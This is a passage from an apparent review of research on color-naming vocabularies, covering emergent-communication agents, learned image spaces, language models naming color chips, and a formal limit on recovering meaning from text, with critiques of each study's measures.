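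Context ease is the CIELAB distance between the target and the distractor closest to it. For the same target, English speakers chose less informative words when context ease was higher. An extra 50 units of context ease lowered informativeness by about 0.5, close to the difference in informativeness between "magenta" and "purple". Gualdoni and Boleda found no such effect in Mandarin, but they had only 60 usable rounds.

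A vocabulary's score is the average informativeness of the words used across many rounds. Gualdoni and Boleda argue that an intermediate score is best. In a simulation with English names, speakers who used a broad name whenever it was enough, and a specific one otherwise, won 98% of rounds with an average informativeness of 2.78. Speakers who used only broad names won 93%, with an average of 2.56, and those who used only specific names won 96%, with an average of 3.99. Specific names sometimes fail where broad ones would work, because a bluish and a greenish color can both be "teal".

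The measure treats a word's colors as one compact region, so it works poorly for words like "bright" and "dark", which apply to colors all over the space. People used them in some of the hardest rounds, but these words score very low because their colors are so far apart. An agent's word would also score low if it covered several separate patches of color, however useful it was in the game.

Semantic drift measures how far a word has moved from its human meaning. Zhang and colleagues average the coordinates of all the colors that people called "green", do the same for the agents, and take the CIELAB distance between the two averages. The drift of a vocabulary is the mean of these distances over all the words the agents use, so a rare word counts as much as a common one. The measure misses changes that leave the average in place, as would happen if "green" lost its typical shades and spread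 equally in opposite directions.

### Learning English, then playing

The speaker's network passes each of the three colors through its own block of 512 units, combines the results in a fourth block, and then assigns a probability to each word. The target, which is the color to name, always comes first so that the network can distinguish it from the two distractors. The experimenters can replace the distractors' part of the input with zeros to test whether seeing them matters.

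The listener's network turns the word and each color into lists of numbers, all the same length. It scores each color by multiplying the color's list by the word's list, number by number, and adding up the products. The color with the highest score gets the highest probability.

Both agents first learn from most of the human rounds through supervised learning. Training raises the probability the speaker gives to the word the person used and the probability the listener gives to the color the person meant. On 3,000 other rounds, speakers that saw the distractors chose the same word as the person 79% of the time, compared with 75% for those that didn't. Speakers can't reach 100% because people don't always use the same word for the same color. Listeners picked the right color 90% of the time.

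The agents then play with each other on computer-generated color triplets without human names. They learn by REINFORCE, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the listener gives to the target. Chaabouni and colleagues use the same score with the sign reversed. The reward does not depend on English usage or CIELAB distance, so a word that would confuse any English speaker can earn the full reward if it leads this listener to the target.

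### Does it help to see the distractors?

Zhang and colleagues compared agents that saw the distractors during both stages of training, during one or during neither.

| Training | Change in informativeness per 50 units of context ease | Average informativeness | Words used | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, distractors hidden | 0 | 3.59 | 8.5 | 14.7 |
| Supervised, distractors visible | −0.15 | 3.23 | 12.7 | 20.3 |
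| Supervised and play, always hidden | 0 | 5.28 | 21.1 | 46.2 |
| Supervised and play, visible only in play | −0.10 | 2.53 | 32.6 | 48.4 |
| Supervised and play, always visible | −0.10 | 2.60 | 34.5 | 47.3 |
| People | −0.40 | 2.78 | 49 | – |

Speakers that never saw the distractors could not adapt to them. Speakers that did see them chose more informative words in harder rounds, as people do, but the effect was about a quarter as strong.

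After supervised learning, the speakers used only 12.7 of the 49 words, even when they could see the distractors. This is probably because the training data are uneven. The most common word has 2,585 examples and the average word has 328, so a common word is usually the safer guess. Playing the game with each other raised the number of words they used to 34.5, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as a richer and more adaptive vocabulary.

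However, drift more than doubled during play, so the agents' words no longer meant quite what they mean in English. Examples from agents trained on close rounds suggest that the changes were uneven. Those agents still said "green", "purple" and "red" for typical cases in easy rounds, but one of them began to use "gray" for a green a person had called "sage", and "concrete" for a color a person had called "mauve". If such changes mostly affect less common words, they weigh heavily in the drift score, which counts every word equally.

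### Practice on only easy or only hard rounds

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the agents' words adapt to the distinctions the agents need to make. After supervised learning, some pairs played only far rounds, some only close rounds, and others an equal mix. All pairs then took the same test, with half far and half close rounds.

All the pairs won nearly every far round and roughly 70% to 80% of the close ones, and the pairs trained on close rounds did best. Pairs used "pink" for a narrower range of colors after close rounds than after far rounds. Linguists have traditionally explained such narrowing in real languages by changes in what speakers need to talk about, and the simulation shows that these changes alone can cause it. But the three groups hardly differed in the total number of words or in average informativeness, which Zhang and colleagues had not expected.

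Playing made the agents less sensitive to context. Before play, 50 extra units of context ease lowered informativeness by 0.35. After play, they lowered it by 0.25 for pairs trained on close rounds, 0.20 for the mixed group and 0.15 for pairs trained on far rounds. Playing can create this sensitivity in agents that learned English without seeing the distractors, but agents that learned English by imitating people lose some of their sensitivity.

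### "Green" breaks up

In their 2026 follow-up, Zhang and colleagues found that after the agents played, the colors an agent called "green" no longer formed one region of CIELAB, as they roughly do for people, but were scattered across separate parts of it. They measured this with Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik's convex-hull ratio, but weighted all words equally instead of by size.

Convexity fell from 0.60 after supervised learning to 0.24 after play with one listener. Over the same period, the agents' success rate in the game rose from 87% to 94%, and the drift of their words away from English rose from 10.3 to 39.7.

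Vocabulary size can't fully explain why the score is so high after supervised learning. The researchers suggest that it's high because those agents use few words, and small vocabularies are easier to keep convex. But speakers given more practice with rare words used 28.6 words after supervised learning and still scored 0.60. Agents that had played with one listener used 31.8 words and scored 0.24, so most of the drop must come from playing with the listener.

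A word also loses informativeness when it scatters into distant patches, because its colors lie farther apart. This may account for some of the apparent move toward human efficiency in the 2025 study, where average informativeness fell from 3.23 to 2.60 during play, close to the human 2.78. Zhang and colleagues took the drop as a sign of greater efficiency.

### Why CIELAB doesn't hold the words together

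As the earlier example with four grays showed, a discrimination game doesn't require the colors under one word to be alike. Here too, the reward depends only on whether one listener can tell three colors apart. In close rounds, words that cover scattered colors can even be an advantage.

For example, suppose agents have four words, A to D, for twelve shades in a row, and each round shows the listener a target color and one distractor. If both colors have the same word, the listener has to guess.

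| Words for the twelve shades | Success rate when the distractor is next to the target | Success rate when it is at least six steps away |
|---|---|---|
| AAA BBB CCC DDD | 64% | 100% |
| ABCD ABCD ABCD | 100% | 90% |

If the two kinds of round are equally common, agents win 82% of rounds with the compact words and 95% with the striped words. A real network is unlikely to learn such fine stripes, because its output tends to change gradually with its input, but larger patches could give it some of the same advantage.

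People can get around this problem by combining words, as in "the darker blue", or by switching between overlapping words, such as "purple" and "magenta", depending on how hard the round is. The agents can learn to switch between words but can't combine them. They also face harder close rounds than the ones they learned from, because their training data includes only the human close rounds that a single English word had solved, while the computer generates close rounds without checking that any English word would work. The agents may be giving words like "concrete" new uses partly to make distinctions that take English speakers several words.

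If this is right, agents that play only far rounds should keep more compact words than agents that play only close rounds. Neither study reports convexity for those two groups.

Zhang and colleagues emphasize a different cause, which they call "conceptual pacts". The term comes from research on conversation, where two people who talk repeatedly settle on their own way of referring to something. When a speaker has only one listener, a private agreement about "green" works as well as the public meaning.

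### More listeners and more practice with rare words

To discourage private agreements, Zhang and colleagues had one speaker play with 5 or 30 listeners, each of which had learned English separately. The speaker met the listeners one after another, and an agreement with one would be of little use with the next. The total number of rounds was the same as before, so each listener took part in six of the 30 passes through the training data when there were 5 listeners, and in one when there were 30. This is a limited model of a community because the listeners never play with each other.

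They also tested whether words scatter because the agents never learned the rare ones properly. They upsampled the supervised training data, copying examples of rare words until each word had at least 100 or 200 examples.

| Listeners | Upsampling | Success rate | Words used | Informativeness | Convexity | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised learning only) | None | 87% | 13.6 | 3.18 | 0.60 | 10.3 |
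| None (supervised learning only) | 200 | 87% | 35.9 | 3.36 | 0.42 | 12.2 |
| 1 | None | 94% | 31.8 | 2.62 | 0.24 | 39.7 |
| 1 | 200 | 94% | 42.6 | 2.74 | 0.20 | 27.1 |
| 5 | 100 | 93% | 31.4 | 2.49 | 0.30 | 37.4 |
| 30 | None | 92% | 21.7 | 2.38 | 0.31 | 49.2 |
| 30 | 100 | 92% | 29.7 | 2.39 | 0.37 | 37.7 |
| 30 | 200 | 93% | 37.2 | 2.48 | 0.26 | 27.7 |
| People | – | – | 49 | 2.78 | 0.32 | – |

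Without upsampling, going from 1 listener to 5 and then 30 raised convexity from 0.24 to 0.28 and 0.31. It also cut the vocabulary from 31.8 words to 23.6 and 21.7, which could by itself explain the higher convexity. Three of the rows above are easier to compare because their vocabularies all have about 30 words. Their convexity was 0.24 with 1 listener, 0.30 with 5 and 0.37 with 30. More listeners therefore seem to raise convexity even when the vocabulary stays about the same size, although the first of these rows had no upsampling and the other two did. At the highest level of upsampling, 5 and 30 listeners both gave 0.26.

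Upsampling alone didn't make the words more convex. With one listener, convexity fell slightly, from 0.24 to 0.20. Poor learning of rare words is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the scattering, and common words such as "green" scatter too.

Upsampling kept words closer to their English meanings, cutting drift from 39.7 to 27.1 with one listener. Without upsampling, adding listeners raised drift to 49.2. This is surprising because each new listener already knows English and should pull the speaker back toward it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that playing with a group favors conventions that are consistent but less human-like. That explanation is hard to accept because the listeners never meet.

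New learners might work better than new listeners, since learners tended to make scattered words more compact in Carlsson and colleagues' chains. Zhang and colleagues simulated only one generation, and they note that studying change over generations would require training new agents on the output of earlier ones.

They conclude that 30 listeners with moderate upsampling give the most human-like vocabulary overall, but this depends on which measure matters most. With one listener and strong upsampling, vocabulary size and informativeness are closer to those of people, and the words drift less. The main evidence for 30 listeners is convexity, which is 0.37 with 30 listeners, 0.20 with one, and 0.32 for people.

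### What a human score of 0.32 says about the measure

A score of 0.32 means that, for the average English color word, only about a third of the colors inside its convex hull were labeled with that word. This low score mostly reflects how the researchers prepared the data, so it is not strong evidence against the idea that human color categories are convex.

Carlsson and colleagues gave each chip in the World Color Survey its most common word before scoring convexity, and the languages turned out highly convex. The English data instead consist of single rounds, each with the word one speaker chose for one set of distractors. Suppose ten shades in a row are all purple, but speakers happened to call the middle four "magenta". The convex hull of "purple" contains all ten shades but only six carry the word, so "purple" scores 0.6. Its meaning may still be perfectly convex, because the speakers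 who said "magenta" could have said "purple" too.

Odd answers lower the score further, since a single player who calls a beige "purple" stretches the hull for "purple" across many colors with other names. Imel and Zaslavsky note more generally that noisy data can produce a score below 1 even if the underlying categories are convex. Words like "dark" probably lower the English average too, and each of them counts as much as "green" in that average.

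The words of agents that only imitated people were therefore nearly twice as convex as people's own. These agents had averaged out individual quirks and dropped most of the overlapping words. After playing, agents scored close to the human value, but English words score low largely because they overlap, while the agents' words score low at least partly because they are scattered. The hull ratio doesn't distinguish overlap from scatter, so a score near 0.32 is weak evidence that a vocabulary is human-like.

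The hull ratio was designed for categories with sharp borders, so a measure that uses probabilities would do better. Ranjan and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) propose one in *When Efficient Communication Explains Convexity*. For each word, they find how likely each color is when someone uses that word, then compute the hull ratio for the colors above a low threshold. They repeat this with higher and higher thresholds and average the results.

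Suppose the probabilities for four colors in a row are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2. With thresholds of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the colors at or above each threshold always form an unbroken stretch, so the word scores 1 even though it has no sharp border. If the probabilities are 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1, the three higher thresholds select the first and third colors but not the second, and the score is 0.75. A "purple" that becomes less likely where "magenta" becomes more likely could still have a single peak, while a scattered "green" would have several.

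This would be easy to apply to the agents, because the speaker's network gives a probability for every word. It would be harder for people, since few colors in the English data came up more than once. Gualdoni and Boleda found only 2,524 repeated targets, with about two names each, so researchers would have to combine the answers for similar colors.

### Drift in the two studies

In the 2025 study, drift was 20.3 after supervised learning and 47.3 after playing with one listener. In the 2026 study, it was 10.3 and 39.7. The lower values are not good evidence that the newer agents stay closer to English, because Zhang and colleagues also changed the colors. The generated colors in the first study excluded grayish shades, and those in the second included all levels of saturation. The second study also stored coordinates to one decimal place instead of as whole numbers, but that should make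 little difference.

The choice of test colors can produce drift even if no word has changed its meaning. Suppose people and agents use "blue" for the same colors, spread evenly over chromas from 20 to 80. The human average is 50. If the agents' test contains no colors with a chroma below 40, their average is 60, and "blue" gets a drift of 10. Some of the drift in the 2025 study may come from this. Even in the 2026 study, a speaker that imitated people perfectly would probably show some drift, because the agents name generated colors, while the human averages come from the rounds that people won with one word.

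It is also unclear how much of a word's English meaning remains after a drift of 40. If an agent used a word for colors picked at random, the word's average would lie near the middle of the color space, so for many vivid colors its drift from the human average could easily be 40 or more. However, a two-dimensional map of one speaker's internal word representations in the 2025 study showed the main color groups largely intact after play, with "aqua", "turquoise" and "cyan" still between blue and green. Neither study compares the agents with a speaker that uses the English words at random, which would show how much meaning remains.

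## Do the results hold when the meaning space is learned from images or text?

Nearly all the color agents so far used CIELAB for their inputs, for their rewards or to score their vocabularies. Researchers can test how much that choice matters by replacing CIELAB with a space that a network learned for another purpose, such as recognizing objects or predicting text. Learned spaces have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and nobody adjusted their distances to match the color differences people see. People still influence them, because people took the photographs, wrote the text and often labeled both.

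### Color borders in a network that never had to name a color

*Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* describes a test of ResNet-18, a standard image network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 kinds of object. Its last layer chooses one of the 1,000 labels using 512 numbers that the earlier layers compute from the picture. The researchers replaced this layer with one that sorted colors and left the rest of the network unchanged, so the new layer could use only the color information that training on object recognition had already put into those numbers.

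The method, called match-to-sample, comes from research on animals, which can't tell experimenters what they see. In one experiment, pigeons learned to match colors to three samples and then saw new colors, and the experimenters noted the hues at which the birds switched from one sample to another. With different samples, the birds still switched at about the same hues. The network version has four steps:

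1. Choose narrow bands of hue, evenly spaced around the hue circle.
2. Train the new layer to tell the bands apart, using pictures of the word "color" written in a hue from one of the bands.
3. Show the network hues from the whole circle and record which band it assigns each one to.
4. Shift all the bands slightly and start again with a fresh layer.

Suppose two neighboring bands lie at 0° and 60° on the circle. A network without color categories should switch from one to the other near 30°. If both bands move by 20°, the switch should move to about 50°. If the switch stays near 30°, the network's description of color must change quickly there, as it would at a border between two categories.

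In 900 runs with four to nine bands, the switches mostly stayed in place, and the researchers counted seven borders around the circle. The pattern overlapped by 74% with a simulation of fixed categories and by 48% with one in which the borders moved with the bands, and it differed significantly from both.

A second method used a search program that started with random sets of seven borders and kept the sets whose categories the network learned fastest. It arrived at the same borders as the first method except the one between green and turquoise, which is also where people disagree most.

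Ten people, including two of the researchers, then did a similar task on a tablet. In each of 1,225 trials, they chose which of seven colored disks best matched a central color. The borders between their color categories also tended to stay in place as the disks changed. Like the network, they had narrow categories between red and yellow and a broad one for green. The researchers conclude that the two sets of borders largely agree, though they mainly compared the patterns by eye.

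The hue circle could have produced some of the agreement. It came from HSV, a simple rearrangement of a screen's red, green and blue values, in which equal steps don't look equally large. As the macaque researchers warned, uneven steps can look like categories, and the people and the network were tested on the same uneven circle. But when the same kind of network was trained on the same photographs to tell natural scenes from man-made ones, it had some fixed borders too, but they didn't divide the hues in a human-like way. The circle and the photographs therefore can't explain the whole result, and learning to recognize objects must have contributed.

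The experiment shows that some human-like hue borders can emerge without CIELAB and without any communication about color. It covers only fully saturated hues, leaving out brown, pink, gray, black and white, so it can't show whether a learned space would correct the CIELAB agents' failure to separate light from dark. The 1,000 object labels also came from people, who may pay most attention to objects whose colors matter to them. The researchers suggest training networks on photographs from different cultures to see whether the borders follow the local color words.

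### Agents that name photographs

Tucker and colleagues, whose complexity penalty produced human-like color vocabularies, also had agents communicate about a learned space. They repeated their experiment with ManyNames, a collection of 25,000 photographs with about 36 English responses naming an object in each. For example, most people might call an object "bird" while others call it "duck".

An image network replaces CIELAB. It turns each picture into 512 numbers, and a second network adds noise to imitate imperfect perception. The game is otherwise the same as with colors.

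Similarity follows the same rule as before. In the color model, the mismatch between the clouds for two chips that are d units apart is

d² / (2 × 64)

Clouds 20 units apart have a mismatch of 3.1, and clouds 40 units apart have a mismatch of 12.5. The photograph agents also minimize a squared distance, but between lists of 512 numbers. Two photographs are close in the learned space if the network gives them similar lists, whether or not people would find them similar.

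The pictures had 442 different most common names, and the agents trained on pictures whose most common name was in a random fifth of these names. They then played with pictures that nobody had given any of the names in that fifth. Agents under more pressure to send informative words did better on the new pictures. In the hardest version, the listener chose among 32 pictures, so guessing would win about 3% of games. The best agents, whose messages combined four symbols, won about 60%, more than three times as many as agents that used arbitrary symbols.

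Tucker and colleagues compared the agents' words with English using GloVe, which represents each English word as a list of numbers computed from how words occur together in text. In samples of 100 pictures, they checked whether pictures whose English names were close in GloVe also got agent words that were close to each other. The correlation was about zero when the agents' words carried little information, rose as the words became more informative, peaked when they were about as informative as English names, and then fell.

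This extends the color result to a space with far more dimensions, since the agents resembled people most when they compressed meanings about as much as people do. But English also influenced the experiment in less obvious ways. The most common English names for the two pictures in a training round always differed, so the agents never had to distinguish two pictures that most English speakers call "dog". Networks of this kind also usually learn from photographs that people have sorted into named categories, so a space learned this way may be a less neutral starting point than CIELAB.

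### Learning words in context and using them without it

When both agents can see the alternatives, they may agree on words that work only in that situation. Gualdoni, Tucker and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging semantics and pragmatics in information-theoretic emergent communication*, asked how agents could still develop words that make sense on their own.

Their agents saw two objects from the same ManyNames photograph, such as two baseball players, and only the speaker knew which was the target. A program chose the object in the photograph most similar to the target as the distractor. After training, the speaker had to name the target without the distractor, as the English speakers had done.

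Gualdoni and colleagues trained 270 pairs of agents to pursue a weighted mix of winning, informativeness and simplicity, using different weights. They then compared agents trained on the most English-like mix with agents that pursued a single goal. The comparison with English uses NID, the older version of gNID, where 0 also means identical.

| Training goal | Success rate | NID from English | Difference from English in number of words | Difference in complexity (bits) |
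|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning only | 95% | 0.84 | 559 | 1.76 |
| Informativeness only | 83% | 0.60 | 1,687 | 2.80 |
| Simplicity only | 58% | 0.99 | 381 | 5.21 |
| Most English-like mix | 72% | 0.55 | 22 | 1.48 |

Agents rewarded only for winning won the most games, but their words carried almost no information about the objects themselves. When the listener tried to reconstruct the target from the word, the average squared error was about 20, compared with 0.23 for the most English-like agents. The agents that Bouchacourt and Baroni tested on random noise had the same weakness, since their words also worked only as comparisons.

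The most English-like mix gave informativeness a weight of 0.98, simplicity 0.015 and winning 0.005. Gualdoni and colleagues conclude that pressure for informativeness is the main driver, but that weaker pressures for the other two goals are also necessary. The weights somewhat exaggerate the difference between the goals because they multiply quantities measured on different scales. Although the researchers picked this mix for its resemblance to English, the agents' vocabulary was still quite different, with an NID of 0.55. This makes the near match in the number of words weaker evidence than it looks.

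### Language models that name colors

Large language models learn mainly by predicting text, so they can pick up human color words without playing a game. Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, tested 39 models from the Gemini, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Olmo 2 and GPT-2 families.

The models named each of the survey's 330 chips, one at a time, with no memory of earlier answers. The prompt gave the chip's red, green and blue screen values as three numbers between 0 and 1, such as 0.28, 0.13 and 0.27, and listed 14 English words to choose from, including "peach", "lavender" and "maroon". Models that accept images also saw the chips as colored squares. Imel and Zaslavsky compared the answers with those from a 2014 study of American English speakers.

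Many models did surprisingly badly, often making fewer distinctions than English speakers do. Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma model, with 27 billion weights, came closest to English. Larger models and models with extra training in following instructions usually did better, but Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights and this extra training, still matched English poorly. A few models produced categories more like those of Mayoruna, one of the survey's languages, than those of English.

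Imel and Zaslavsky tracked Olmo's progress using versions that its developers had published from different stages of training. Training on up to 6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of ordinary text improved the model's match with English only slightly. Most of the improvement came within the first 1,000 steps of a second stage, whose data included examples of following instructions. The earlier training may have taught the model more about color than it could express when answering questions.

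Showing the colors to the larger models did not help them and sometimes made them worse, although it seemed to help smaller ones. When Imel and Zaslavsky gave the four best models CIELAB coordinates instead of screen values, all four did worse, and their categories became noisy. Imel and Zaslavsky interpret this as a key difference between how people and language models represent color, but unfamiliar notation is a simpler explanation. Few people could name the color with coordinates 53.2, 80.1 and 67.2, which is the pure red in the earlier example. CIELAB coordinates give a small network that learns from scratch a useful arrangement of the colors. A language model receives the coordinates as text, so it must already have learned that arrangement.

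### Passing invented words from prompt to prompt

A model that names colors well might only be reproducing its training text. To test this, Imel and Zaslavsky ran iterated learning chains with invented words, following Xu, Dowman and Griffiths's experiment with people.

Each generation is a new prompt to the same model. The prompt lists examples, each with three numbers labeled "features" and an invented word such as "Tovo" or "Feglu", with no mention of color. The chains otherwise work much as they did with people, starting from random words and running for up to 13 generations. Imel and Zaslavsky also added a 14-word language, which needs 84 examples. The prompt also includes the model's ten most recent answers, because without them the chains more often ended with one word for everything.

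The main experiment tested Gemini 2.0, the largest Gemma, Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion weights, and Llama 3.3. After roughly four generations, all four had turned the random words into efficient vocabularies near the information-bottleneck limit curve. The vocabularies also became more like those in the survey. Only Gemini's final vocabularies covered the human range of complexity, while those of the other three stayed at the simple end.

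The gap may have more to do with handling long lists of examples than with color. Before each generation labeled the chips, the experimenters checked whether the model could repeat the words in its own examples. In languages of two to six words, all four models got about 80% or more right. With 14 words, only Gemini sometimes reached that level, and most of the others moved to simple vocabularies immediately. Four smaller models did much worse. Of their 20 chains, 19 ended with one word and one ended with two.

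Imel and Zaslavsky checked in two ways whether Gemini was doing more than grouping chips with similar screen values. First, they replaced the model with a simple program that gave each chip the word of the example with the closest screen values. With 14 words, Gemini's vocabularies were more efficient and more human-like than the program's. The other models matched human languages less well than the program did. Second, they rotated Gemini's final vocabularies around the hue circle, which made them less efficient and less like human ones. Rotation gave less conclusive results for the other models.

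These checks suggest that Gemini used something beyond the distances between screen values, possibly what it had learned about color from human text. The prompt doesn't mention color, but a model trained on many color codes might recognize them. Another experiment by Imel and Zaslavsky makes this more plausible. They ran chains with circles that differed in size and in the angle of a line inside them. Gemini did poorly when the prompt described each circle with two numbers, and it developed compact categories only when it was given pictures. They note that text online often describes colors in numbers but probably never describes such circles that way.

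Griffiths and Kalish's result suggests that Gemini's chains probably reflect its own expectations, which come from training data full of human color words. Imel and Zaslavsky argue that Gemini has a general tendency toward efficient categories, and the circle pictures give some support for this. For color, however, using invented words doesn't show whether the results come from such a tendency or from knowledge of human color words. It would help to compare the final vocabularies with English as well as with the survey languages, as Xu and colleagues did for people.

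The models in the main experiment date from late 2024 and early 2025, and their makers have since released much stronger ones. Gemini's lead over the other three therefore doesn't show that current models have the same limits. The other three seemed to struggle with long lists of examples, which newer models handle better.

### What a color word leaves out

*A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora* (Cheng and Cotterell, August 2026) seems to conflict with these findings. It proves a limit on how well any system can recover what a speaker meant from the words alone. More text or a better network can't raise this limit, because it depends only on how uncertain the meaning remains once the words are known.

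H(M|U) is the uncertainty about meaning, in bits, that remains after an utterance. Context would resolve part of it, and the rest would remain even if the listener knew the whole context. In a color game, the context is the set of chips that both players see.

Suppose a speaker may mean any of eight equally likely shades and has two words, each covering four of them. Identifying the shade takes 3 bits, and the word provides 1. If the listener sees three chips and the word fits only one, the context provides the other 2 bits. Without the chips, the listener must guess among four shades and is right 25% of the time.

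The theorem puts a ceiling on the listener's chance of being right, p:

p ≤ 1 − [H(M|U) − H₂(p)] / log₂(n − 1)

Here n is the number of possible meanings, and H₂(p) is the information in a yes-or-no answer that is "yes" with probability p. For the eight shades, the ceiling is about 63%, which is correct but loose, since the best possible listener reaches only 25%. The proof uses an inequality that the information theorist Robert Fano derived in the 1950s, and it is valid for a finite list of meanings like this one.

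Colors vary continuously, so a listener can't be expected to name the exact color. Cheng and Cotterell count a guess as right if it falls within a chosen distance, or tolerance, of the target. They divide the space into cells around points at least twice that distance apart and apply the first theorem to the cells. They assume that any guess within the tolerance falls in the target's cell, which is not always true. Suppose the tolerance is 20 and two cells on a line have their centers at 0 and 40, with a border at 20. If the target is at 18, a guess at 22 is off by only 4 but falls in the wrong cell. The ceiling for cells is therefore not strictly a ceiling for colors. A corrected version would have to accept guesses in neighboring cells, which would raise the ceiling.

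### The color experiment

Cheng and Cotterell tested their result on 38,975 rounds of the game that Monroe, Hawkins and colleagues had run, keeping only rounds in which the listener picked the right patch. The meaning of a message was the target's position in CIELAB, with each coordinate rescaled from 0 to 1. They fed the messages, such as "darkish red", to six language models with 2 to 14 billion weights, three of which had also been trained on images. They then used a small network to predict the target's coordinates from each model's internal activity.

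With a tolerance of 0.2, the estimated ceiling was 70%, and no model exceeded it. The tolerance is generous. If the rescaling used the full range of screen colors, 0.2 corresponds to 20 units of lightness but nearly 40 units on each of the other two axes. The rescaled distance would then give lightness about twice as much weight as the other two coordinates, so it would no longer be the CIELAB distance.

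The 70% ceiling also depends partly on the models. Players typed so many different messages that Cheng and Cotterell couldn't count how often each one went with each cell. Instead, they trained a classifier to predict the cell from the language models' activity, and used its average error score to estimate how much uncertainty about the cell remains once the message is known. A weak classifier makes the messages look less informative than they are, which lowers the ceiling, while testing the classifier partly on its own training data can raise it. Models that understood the messages better could produce a higher ceiling. The fact that six models stayed below 70% is therefore consistent with the theory but only a weak test of it.

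### How both results can be true

The two studies test different abilities. Imel and Zaslavsky gave models a color and asked for a word, while Cheng and Cotterell gave models a word and asked for the color that one speaker had in mind. A model could correctly identify which colors count as purple and still have no way to tell from the word alone which purple someone meant, and a person would have the same problem.

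The information bottleneck predicts this. Identifying one of 330 equally likely chips takes 8.4 bits, and even the survey's most complex naming system, at 2.65 bits, leaves at least 5.7 of them unresolved. Efficient vocabularies are small partly because listeners can usually infer the rest from context, as the human players did when they looked at the three patches.

Cheng and Cotterell's theorem limits what a system can recover from a single message without its context, which is a narrower limit than the paper's title suggests. A body of text contains many messages that supply context for each other. For example, a web page that lists "crimson" beside its color code links the word to a place in color space entirely in writing. Such text is a likely reason Gemini can name a color from its screen values. As with the CIELAB agents, these links depend on people who measured the colors.

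Cheng and Cotterell suggest adding context as a next step. An experimenter could give a language model the message and the codes of the three patches, without saying which is the target. Because the data include only successful rounds, they assume that the message and context together determine the target, so the ceiling should rise to 100% and any remaining errors would come from the model.
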